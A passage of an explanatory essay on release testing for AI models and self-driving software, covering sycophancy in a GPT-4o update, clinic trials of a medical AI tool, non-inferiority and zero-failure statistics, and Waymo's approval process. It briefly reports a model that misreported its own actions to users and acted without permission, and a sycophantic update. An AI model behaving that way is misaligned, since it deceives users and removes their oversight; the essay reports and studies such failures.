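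Users' opinions were still useful evidence, since their complaints after the launch helped reveal the fault. The problem was relying on average approval. A developer can also grade a sample of conversations from both groups for particular faults, as OpenAI now does in deployment simulation. This could have worked in April 2025 only if someone had decided beforehand that sycophancy was worth measuring.

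OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a candidate before launch. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

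In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that behavior now carries more weight. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had become less lazy, but it was not always honest with users about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. An A/B test based on approval might well have favored this model, since many users dislike being interrupted with requests for permission.

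Users can also continue to approve of a model after evidence against it has emerged. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day. The protesters' attachment to the model does not show whether it was good for them.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

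Few medical AI products have gone through a field trial that measured patients' health. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

Two large field trials have compared clinicians who had Penda's AI Consult with colleagues who did not. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had in effect assigned the clinicians at random. Independent doctors rated the records of a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared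 with 4.3% of the other group's patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

Penda also ran the tool for clinicians in the control group but hid its alerts, so it knew which ones they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts corrected only slightly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who could not. The alerts were mostly sound, so Penda concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them. After it began coaching the clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers, they corrected more of the problems. Without the hidden alerts, Penda would have had no baseline for judging whether the visible ones were making a difference.

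Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a more demanding trial of the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in judged whether treatment had failed. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

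Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These raw rates are hard to compare because patients were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or a large harm unlikely, but leaves open whether the tool helped a little. It was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool.

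Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate in notes written by clinicians with AI Consult. Judged by the notes alone, the tool would look like a success, but the result for treatment failure was inconclusive. Better notes may reflect better care, but the tool also prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, which could improve the record of a visit without changing what happens to the patient.

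The clinicians supervised the model as well as using it, because they could override any advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial measured the combined performance of the model and these clinicians, so other clinicians might get different results with the same model.

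As Agweyu and colleagues point out, their results are also limited to one version of the model. By the time the journal accepted their paper in June 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Reusing an earlier trial for a new version

Repeating a randomized trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows that data from an earlier trial can sometimes limit how large or small the effect of a model outside that trial could be. For each type of patient, the researchers check whether any model in the trial gave the same output as the new one. If one did, the trial provides evidence of how such patients fare. Otherwise, the outcome could be anything from the worst possible to the best. Combining these cases gives a range for the new model's overall effect.

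In the paper's simulation, models alert doctors to patients who may be about to develop a disease. There are four equally large groups of patients, from A (highest risk) to D (lowest). The trial includes two models and a control group without alerts. The developer then considers two candidates. The ranges in this table follow from the paper's survival rates and ignore sampling error:

| Model | Groups with alerts | Accuracy | True survival rate | Range inferred from the trial |
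|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts (in trial) | None | n/a | 30% | n/a |
| Model 1 (in trial) | B | 42.5% | 44% | n/a |
| Model 2 (in trial) | C, D | 37.5% | 57% | n/a |
| Candidate 1 | B, C, D | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| Candidate 2 | A, B | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

Candidate 1 gives no alerts in group A, where 30% of patients survived without them. In group B it gives the same alerts as model 1, and 94% of patients survived with that model. In groups C and D it gives the same alerts as model 2, and 84% and 74% survived with that one. Candidate 1 is more accurate than either model, so Chen and Oberst assume that patients who receive its alerts will do at least as well. Its overall survival rate should then be at least (30 + 94 + 84 + 74) / 4, or about 70%. That is higher than the rate for any model in the trial, so the developer has good evidence for the update without running another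 trial.

Candidate 2 gives alerts in group A, which no model in the trial did, so survival in that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This makes the overall range much wider. Candidate 2 is also the most accurate model in the table, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked it, even though it saves fewer patients than candidate 1. In the simulation, alerts add little in group A, as might happen if doctors were already watching the patients at highest risk.

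The method depends on how much doctors trust the model. Chen and Oberst assume that when two models give the same alert for the same patient, the patient does at least as well with the more accurate model, because doctors who have seen fewer false alarms take alerts more seriously. They also assume that when a model gives no alert, doctors act as they would without any model.

Both assumptions could fail. Doctors may follow a very accurate model even when it is wrong, in which case the patient would have been better off with a model that doctors distrusted. They may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check the patient less often.

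A trial of at least two models can reveal some of these failures. Researchers compare outcomes among patients for whom both models gave the same output. If those patients did worse with the more accurate model, the assumption about accuracy is false. If patients who received no alert from either model fared differently depending on which model their doctors had, the assumption about missing alerts is false. Passing these checks does not prove the assumptions, especially for a candidate much more accurate than any model in the trial. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models that differ in accuracy and in which patients they flag, so that the trial is useful for more later updates.

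The method also assumes that a model affects patients only through its outputs and its accuracy, so it does not cover an update that makes the tool slower. It would be hard to apply to written advice like AI Consult's. Two versions may both show a red light but recommend different drugs, and a developer who matched only the colors would be assuming the choice of drug doesn't matter.

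## The statistics of passing or failing a version

Suppose the current version gets 20 of 500 test questions wrong and the candidate gets 28 of 500 wrong. Whether the candidate passes depends on how large a decline the developer would accept and how sure it wants to be that the real decline is smaller than that.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A conventional significance test checks whether two versions differ by more than chance would usually produce. Here the current version's error rate is 4% and the candidate's is 5.6%. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 24% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. The developer could therefore report "no significant difference," even though the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 1 point fewer errors to 4.2 points more, which means the candidate may make twice as many errors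 as the current version.

A smaller test is even easier to pass. With 50 questions per version, two errors against seven would not be a significant difference either. A developer who counts the lack of a significant difference as a pass has an incentive to test less.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the choice of release rule matters in a simple case. A candidate's true score is 20 points below the current version's, the developer would tolerate a drop of 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. If the developer releases the candidate unless the test detects an excessive drop, the candidate is released 56% of the time. If the developer instead requires evidence that the drop is within 5 points, it is released about once in 1,200 attempts.

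### The non-inferiority test

The second rule is a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn that assumption. Let d be the candidate's measured error rate minus the current version's, SE the standard error of d, and M the margin, the largest increase the developer will accept. The candidate passes if

d + 1.96 × SE < M

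The left side is the top of the 95% confidence interval. If the candidate's true error rate is higher by M or more, the candidate has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, so this is a one-sided 2.5% test. In the example, the left side is 4.2 points, so the candidate would fail with any smaller margin. Failing does not prove that the candidate is worse, and it might still pass a larger test.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test for cases where the new model has advantages that the score does not capture, such as lower cost. The margin is the largest drop in score the developer will accept in exchange for those advantages. It helps to convert the margin into the number of people affected. In a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 500 more wrong answers daily. The same margin would be far too large for a serious harm that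 now occurs once in 10,000 conversations, because it would allow the harm to become 51 times as common. For rare harms, developers can set the margin as a multiple of the current rate.

The developer has to fix the non-inferiority margin before seeing the results. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the upper limit of the confidence interval was 8% higher odds of treatment failure with the tool. The tool would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10%, but anyone who had already seen the 8% could have chosen 10% to make it pass.

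Small permitted losses also add up. Ten updates could each pass while raising the error rate by just under half a percentage point, together taking it from 4% to almost 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed earlier version, or limiting the total loss allowed across a series of releases.

### How many cases a test needs

A test also has to be large enough to pass a good candidate. Its power is the probability that it does so. If both versions have the same true error rate p, a one-sided 2.5% test with 90% power needs approximately this many cases for each version:

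n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error limit and the 1.28 from the 90% power. For an error rate of 4% and a margin of half a point, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.0768 / 0.000025, or about 32,000 cases. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number:

| True rate in both versions | Largest increase allowed | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 point | 8,000 |
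| 4% | 0.5 points | 32,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (the rate doubles) | 210,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (a 10% rise) | 21 million |

The number of cases needed also depends on how good the candidate is. In the second row, a candidate a quarter of a point better than the current version would need only about 14,000 cases for the same chance of passing. One a quarter of a point worse, which is still within the margin, would need about 133,000.

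If the 210,000 cases were real users in a field trial, about 21 would suffer the harm even if the candidate were as safe as the current version, and about 42 if the rate had doubled. So it is better to test for the harm in a simulator, if the simulator can measure it. Running both versions on the same inputs usually reduces the number of cases needed because, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out, inputs on which the versions agree add nothing to the difference between them.

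A strict test rejects every candidate when there is too little data. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to recognize handwritten digits and required each candidate to stay within 3 points of the old version on every digit. The candidates were slightly more accurate on average, but all failed. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples. At a 5% error limit, their method allows for about 41 points of chance variation in a sample that small, so no realistic candidate could have passed.

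### Failures that have never occurred

For the worst failures, the developer hopes to see none at all. The upper limit that a clean test puts on the failure rate depends on the length of the test. If the candidate fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs a test that a candidate with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a failure:

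0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the general answer is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

To be likely to pass, a candidate needs a true failure rate well below one in 10,000. At one in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate has to be about one in 285,000.

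One of the predictions that Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate above about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 conversations in which graders find no such misbehavior, assuming they never miss a case. If they miss half the cases, it takes about 200,000.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 testers write 100 prompts each, the 30,000 prompts will have much in common and will cover less than 30,000 independent prompts would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that with very long tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic conclusion that an assessor's beliefs allow. Without that assumption, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises at first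 as trials without failures accumulate, then falls toward zero. This may be because an extremely long run without failures could mean that the trials were all alike.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997 for testing after a failure has been fixed. The developer keeps the whole record, including the failure, and assumes that the fix changed nothing. This is more cautious than the natural response, which is to start counting again from zero. Suppose the developer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and wants 95% confidence that the next 1,000 cases will be free of failures. It needs about 19,000 cases in total if none fail and 38,500 if one does. After a failure at case 10,000, the cautious rule therefore requires another 28,500 cases, while starting over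 would require 19,000. Even the cautious rule is too lenient if the fix made the model worse, which is a real possibility when fixing means retraining.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

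The result became a standard argument that road testing alone cannot prove a car safe before release. The problem is worse for updates because, strictly speaking, the mile count restarts with each version. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so each version covers 12 million miles. If there are no deaths, the developer can conclude only that the death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human average.

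Developers therefore also measure more frequent events, such as minor collisions or near misses. They can get a result much sooner this way, but these events are useful measures only if versions with fewer of them also cause fewer deaths. A version that brakes more gently might have fewer rear-end scrapes but a larger number of serious collisions with pedestrians.

### Twenty measures at once

A release decision usually involves many measures, such as accuracy in each language, speed and several kinds of harm. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent measures and raises an alarm whenever one looks significantly worse, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each. A candidate identical to the current version then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one alarm. If the developer instead requires the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on all 20, a good candidate with a 90% chance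 of passing each test has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing them all.

Real measures are usually correlated, which makes both problems less severe. If all 20 rose and fell together, a good candidate would have a 90% chance of passing them all. Most sets of measures fall between that case and full independence.

A common way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% by the number of measures, so that each alarm needs stronger evidence. This protects good candidates, but it also makes harmful ones harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that improved on every part of a test except one, where its decline was slightly larger than the developer's tolerance (2.2 points instead of 2). The table shows how often each rule released it:

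| Release rule | 1 part | 8 parts | 32 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured decline is within the tolerance | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No part shows significant harm, with the adjusted threshold | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Every part passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The excess decline was so small that releasing this candidate would have done little extra damage. The more worrying result is that the second rule became less likely to stop the candidate as the developer checked more parts of the test.

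The non-inferiority rule needs no such adjustment. A harmful candidate gets through only if it passes the test it ought to fail, and adding other tests does not raise the chance of that. The rule does need more power, because a good candidate must have a 99.5% chance of passing each of 20 tests to have a 90% chance of passing them all. With a 4% error rate and a half-point margin, this raises the number of cases per version from 32,000 for one test to about 63,000 for 20.

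Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines the two kinds of test. The company releases a change only if:

1. at least one of the measures it is meant to improve is significantly better;
2. every "guardrail" measure passes a non-inferiority test;
3. no measure is significantly worse;
4. the trial itself shows no sign of a fault, such as groups whose sizes don't match the random assignment.

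For example, a change might aim to increase the minutes people spend on music, with podcast listening as a guardrail. The first condition gives a useless change several chances to succeed by luck, so Spotify divides the significance level by the number of target measures. The second gives a good change several chances to fail, so the company increases the power of each test. Without this correction, a good change with ten independent guardrails, each tested at the common 80% power, has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues note that this second correction had apparently never been discussed in the literature on online experiments.

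Testers can also use fresh data to retest any measure that raises an alarm. If a measure has to look significantly worse in both tests, its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 measures falls from 64% to about 5%. However, both tests then have to detect a real regression. If each has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that both do is 64%, so the second test should be larger than the first.

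Testing many candidates creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. When they tested every candidate on the same data and released any that passed, they released at least one 97.5% of the time. A developer can avoid this by choosing one candidate on development data and testing it once on data not used to choose it. The developer also needs new data to test a repaired candidate.

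### Stopping a test early

These sample sizes are for tests that the developer analyzes once, at the end. In practice people look at results as they arrive, and stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant makes false positives much more common. If a developer compares two equally good versions ten times during a trial, using a 5% threshold each time, the chance that at least one comparison will show a significant difference is about 19%.

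A sequential test allows repeated checks by dividing the permitted error among them. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present one called STEP for comparing two robot policies by their success rates. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses the maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy, and the permitted chance of wrongly declaring one policy better, say 5%.
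2. STEP divides the 5% equally among the 50 possible stopping points, so that each adds 0.1 points. Unused allowance carries over.
3. Before any trial takes place, a computer goes through every possible score, such as four successes for the old policy and nine for the new one after ten trials each. It assigns each score to one of three decisions: the new policy is better, the old one is better, or continue. It makes the stopping regions as large as the error allowance permits.
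4. After each pair of trials, the evaluator looks up the current score. If the trials run out without a decision, the result is inconclusive.

In one experiment, a robot folded a towel using an early and a late version of the same policy. Over 50 trials each, the early version succeeded 56% of the time and the late one 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials per version. With the limit raised to 500 trials, it still needed only 23. But 100 trials each were not enough to decide between two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts.

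The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. In a simulated comparison over several tasks, STEP reached a decision after 392 trials, compared with 554 and 578 for the two other methods. Its advantage was largest in difficult comparisons. In the towel experiment, one of the older methods was slightly faster than STEP, reaching a decision after 17 trials.

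STEP tests whether one policy is better than another, but a developer can use the same approach to test whether it is better by a required margin. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a test of whether a new model beats the current one by at least 2 points. The test stops when the evidence reaches 95% confidence or when success becomes unlikely. In comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of leading models, it used on average 63% of the examples that a fixed-size test needed.

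A developer has more reason to stop early for harm than for success. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for deterioration ten times during each experiment but ran the tests that a change had to pass only once, at the end. This protects users from a bad candidate while still allowing all the evidence for a good one to be collected. A trial that stops after 19 attempts may show which version is better at folding towels, but by the rule of three it could miss a dangerous fault that occurs in one attempt in ten.

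### How much the old version's record counts

The current version may have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and it seems wasteful to ignore them when judging its successor. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use that record to form a prior, a set of probabilities that describes what they believe before the test, and update it as results arrive. But few people can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore makes only one or two statements they can defend and calculates with the least favorable prior that fits them.

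Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before the test that a car is at least 100 times as safe as the average human driver. In the least favorable case, the other 10% is the possibility that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because a much more dangerous car would probably have a fatal crash early in the test. The initial odds in the car's favor are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, which is 2.1 times higher. A car at the human rate has about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so driving that far without one raises the odds by the necessary factor. Bishop and colleagues give this figure, which is a quarter of the original requirement of 275 million miles, but most of the final 95% confidence comes from the assessor's initial 90%.

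The same approach can guide a phased rollout. If the assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults at all, a million miles without an accident justify 95% confidence that the next 3 million will also be accident-free. With a fixed number of cars, those miles take three times as long as the first million. If the fleet has been growing at a constant rate, they take only as long as the first million, so the developer has to reconsider sooner.

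These results hold only while the system stays the same. After an update, Bishop and colleagues would count the old version's miles in full only if the developer can convincingly show that the changes have not reduced safety. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study what happens when that claim is uncertain. In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% sure that each of two versions causes no more than one death per 10 billion miles, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. The goal is 95% confidence that the new version causes no more than one death per 100 million miles. The paper's formula gives these requirements:

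| Old version's miles without a death | New version's miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old version's record greatly reduces the requirement at first, but beyond 460 million miles it starts to increase it. A very long clean record suggests that the old version is almost perfect, which makes "no worse than the old version" a much stronger claim, yet the assessor's doubt about that claim stays at 5%. The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out the least favorable case, in which the old version is nearly flawless and the new one is just above the acceptable death rate. If the assessor were only 80% sure that the new version was no worse, the old miles would not reduce the requirement under the formula at all.

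Reusing evidence from earlier conditions may help only a little, even when the new conditions look easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In the example, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter replace only about 120 in summer. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

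The old record also has to be detailed enough. A log might record that a safety monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not whether each one was unnecessary braking or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

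The main objection to basing confidence in the new version partly on the old one is that it assumes what the test is supposed to prove. The developer wants to know whether the update made the system worse, but to use this method they must first state how confident they are that it didn't. A non-inferiority test can justify that confidence for common errors, but for fatal crashes it would require at least as many miles as the developer hoped to save.

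The answer to the objection depends on the kind of update. Salako and colleagues discuss adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. If the monitor can only prevent dangerous actions, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, which is good reason to think it is no worse. Retraining doesn't provide this assurance because it can change the system's behavior in any situation. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

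For retrained models, the confidence has to come largely from the history of similar updates, which is usually short. By the zero-failure calculation, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one update in 20 makes things worse needs 59 consecutive updates that did not. The developer must also be able to tell that none of those updates made things worse, which is the original problem again when the harms are rare.

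Even a small doubt can dominate the risk in the first weeks after a release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of a system whose makers are 99% sure that it fails no more than once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 1,000. The average risk per use is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

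That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Proving a lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change the result. Reducing that 1% chance would lower it, and so does operation without accidents, though slowly. In another of the paper's examples, the makers are 80% sure of a rate of one in 100,000, and they need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can claim even one in 10,000.

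## Who approves a release and on what evidence

A candidate seldom does better than the current version on everything. It may avoid more collisions but block traffic more often, and both measurements are uncertain. Someone has to decide from results like these whether to release it. At Waymo, committees weigh the results against targets. Another approach is to set a pass mark and approve or reject the candidate on its score alone.

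### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company reviews its driving software before any major change, including safety-relevant updates, new service areas and new vehicle models. Favarò and colleagues list the twelve criteria for these reviews:

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
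| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with an attentive simulated driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
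| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
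| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low," and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, and the ability to suspend the service |

Some of these criteria concern the company's own work as much as the car's driving. The system safety review, for example, is complete only when staff have carried out all the planned hazard analyses and checked the resulting safety requirements. An unfinished analysis could therefore delay the release of a candidate that drives well.

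Before each review, Waymo sets a target for every criterion or reconfirms the existing one. Three groups share the work:

1. Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who recommends the target and later reports on how the candidate did.
2. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers proposes the full set of targets. Once the reports are in, it considers them together and drafts a recommendation.
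3. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision.

Because the targets come first, nobody can choose a margin to fit the result. The board still has a lot of discretion, because Waymo does not combine the twelve results into a total score. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently add up risks from such different sources in a fully numerical way. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing measure seldom makes the risk unacceptable, but a single event can. Such events have blocked an entire release and have led Waymo to restrict software already in service.

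Suppose a candidate is predicted to have 20% fewer collisions than its target allows, but misses its target for improper stops near highways. The board could reject it, decide that the stops are harmless, or approve it only for city streets.

An outsider could not check that decision, because Waymo has not published the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use, then agree on minimum benchmarks. Earlier Waymo papers explain how the company set some of its benchmarks, such as the attentive simulated driver, but they don't give enough information to tell whether a particular release met all twelve targets or whether the board approved it despite a missed target.

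Waymo has internal checks. It maintains a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its process keeps risk acceptably low. Different people write the safety case and run the twelve evaluations, and another reviewer checks the safety case for bias. But they all work for Waymo, which wants to release the software.

### Approval with conditions

The Safety Board also decides how a new version may be used. It can set four kinds of limit:

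- **Driving conditions.** If the evidence is good for light fog but thin for dense fog, the board can exclude dense fog.
- **Speed of the rollout.** Each release has its own plan for spreading through the fleet and from city to city.
- **Total mileage.** The board caps the number of miles the fleet may drive.
- **Mileage in each city.** Two cities may both have rain within the approved range, but in one of them the weather may be harder to predict. The board can allow fewer miles there.

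A mileage cap limits harm while the company learns more, because the expected number of injuries is the injury rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose the reviewers expect one serious injury per 10 million miles but cannot rule out three. Over 50 million miles, the expected number of serious injuries is 5 at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. A cap of 2 million miles reduces these to 0.2 and 0.6, although the car is no safer per mile.

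A phased rollout can provide more evidence. Waymo monitors the cars more closely in the early phases and checks whether they perform as predicted in the review. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and 5% of it has the new version, that version covers 100,000 miles in the first week. If the current version makes 20 improper stops over that distance and the new one makes 40, staff will probably notice. But they will learn almost nothing about serious injuries. The evidence on that risk when deciding whether to lift the cap still comes mainly from simulation and more frequent events such as minor collisions.

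Conditional approval can also be an attractive compromise when half the committee wants to reject a candidate, because limiting it to a small part of the fleet may satisfy everyone. This is reasonable if the members disagree about how a sound candidate will handle unfamiliar situations and the early phases can settle the question. It is much harder to justify if the candidate has already failed a test for a serious hazard, because the people who first encounter it on the road did not agree to the compromise.

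### Fixed pass marks

Tuan and Sanyal propose a simpler rule for AI agents in regulated businesses, such as one that checks a bank's new customers against sanctions lists. The agent goes through a set of test scenarios, and a language model grades each response as a pass or a fail. The overall pass rate determines the verdict:

- **95% or higher:** the agent is approved.
- **From 80% up to 95%:** an authorized person has to review the agent before it goes into service.
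- **Below 80%:** the agent is rejected, and the platform it runs on is supposed to block it.

Agents that act more independently would face more scenarios and a higher pass mark. A digitally signed certificate records the verdict, the scenarios, the results and a description of what the agent may do. It covers one combination of code, model version and encoded regulations. If any of these changes, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to test again. Waymo's reviewers, by contrast, may consider data from earlier versions if the data are still relevant.

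The main advantage of this rule is that anyone with the results can recalculate whether the agent passed. To release an agent that failed with a score of 78%, a manager would have to change or break the rule, and either would leave evidence.

But a pass rate counts every scenario equally. In a suite of 1,000 scenarios, an agent that fails all 40 sanctions checks and passes everything else scores 96% and is approved. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent with a similar weakness in shadow mode at a Vietnamese commercial bank. It handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Their simulation tests eventually exposed the fault. In a test suite with the same results, the agent would score 93% and go to human review. If it failed one of these 29 scenarios instead of two, it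 would score 97% and be approved automatically, although Vietnamese law makes the bank liable for a missed match.

The pass rate also depends on what the suite contains. In the researchers' pilot study, even the best method of generating scenarios covered less than half of the regulatory requirements on average, so an agent could score 100% without being tested on half of them. The scheme tries to prevent this by requiring 95% coverage before anyone issues a certificate, but the highest average coverage in the pilot for any method in any industry was 59%. When the researchers planted faults in the agents, the suites exposed between 40% and 57% of the faults, depending on the method.

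Scores on small suites also depend heavily on chance. Each of the pilot's suites had 30 scenarios, so an agent with a true pass rate of 90% has an 18% chance of scoring above 95%.

### When judgment should override a score

A committee can recognize that two missed sanctions matches matter more than twenty clumsy greetings. It can also respond to a problem that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so no pass mark would have stopped the GPT-4o update, but the company could have acted on its expert testers' unease and held the update back.

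OpenAI launched the update anyway, which also shows the weakness of relying on judgment. The arguments for releasing a model are usually concrete, such as a launch date, a competitor's product or a favorable A/B test, while the argument for waiting may be only that something seems wrong. A committee under pressure can also find reasons to discount a bad result. Waymo's engineers had evidence when they attributed a candidate's extra simulated collisions with pedestrians to more cautious driving, but a company in a hurry could give the same explanation with less evidence.

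In practice, the two approaches overlap. Waymo's collision avoidance criterion includes minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and Tuan and Sanyal's scheme leaves decisions in its middle band to a person. Whether the committee can override a failed test matters more than which approach a developer chooses. A developer could let the committee reject a candidate that passed every threshold, but not approve one that missed a threshold for serious harm. Pressure to release would then have less effect, because the committee could only make the outcome stricter.

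If thresholds stay fixed during a review, some good candidates would fail by chance, especially with a dozen separate thresholds, and some thresholds would turn out to be badly chosen. The developer can correct a bad threshold before the next review, but changing it during the current one would in effect let the candidate's supporters choose the pass mark.

### How testers at nine companies decide

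Most companies that develop driving software have published much less than Waymo about how they decide whether to release an update. *In the Driver's Seat*, an interview study of nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, found no universal threshold for release. The interviewees described a mix of requirements, performance measures, benchmarks and engineering judgment.

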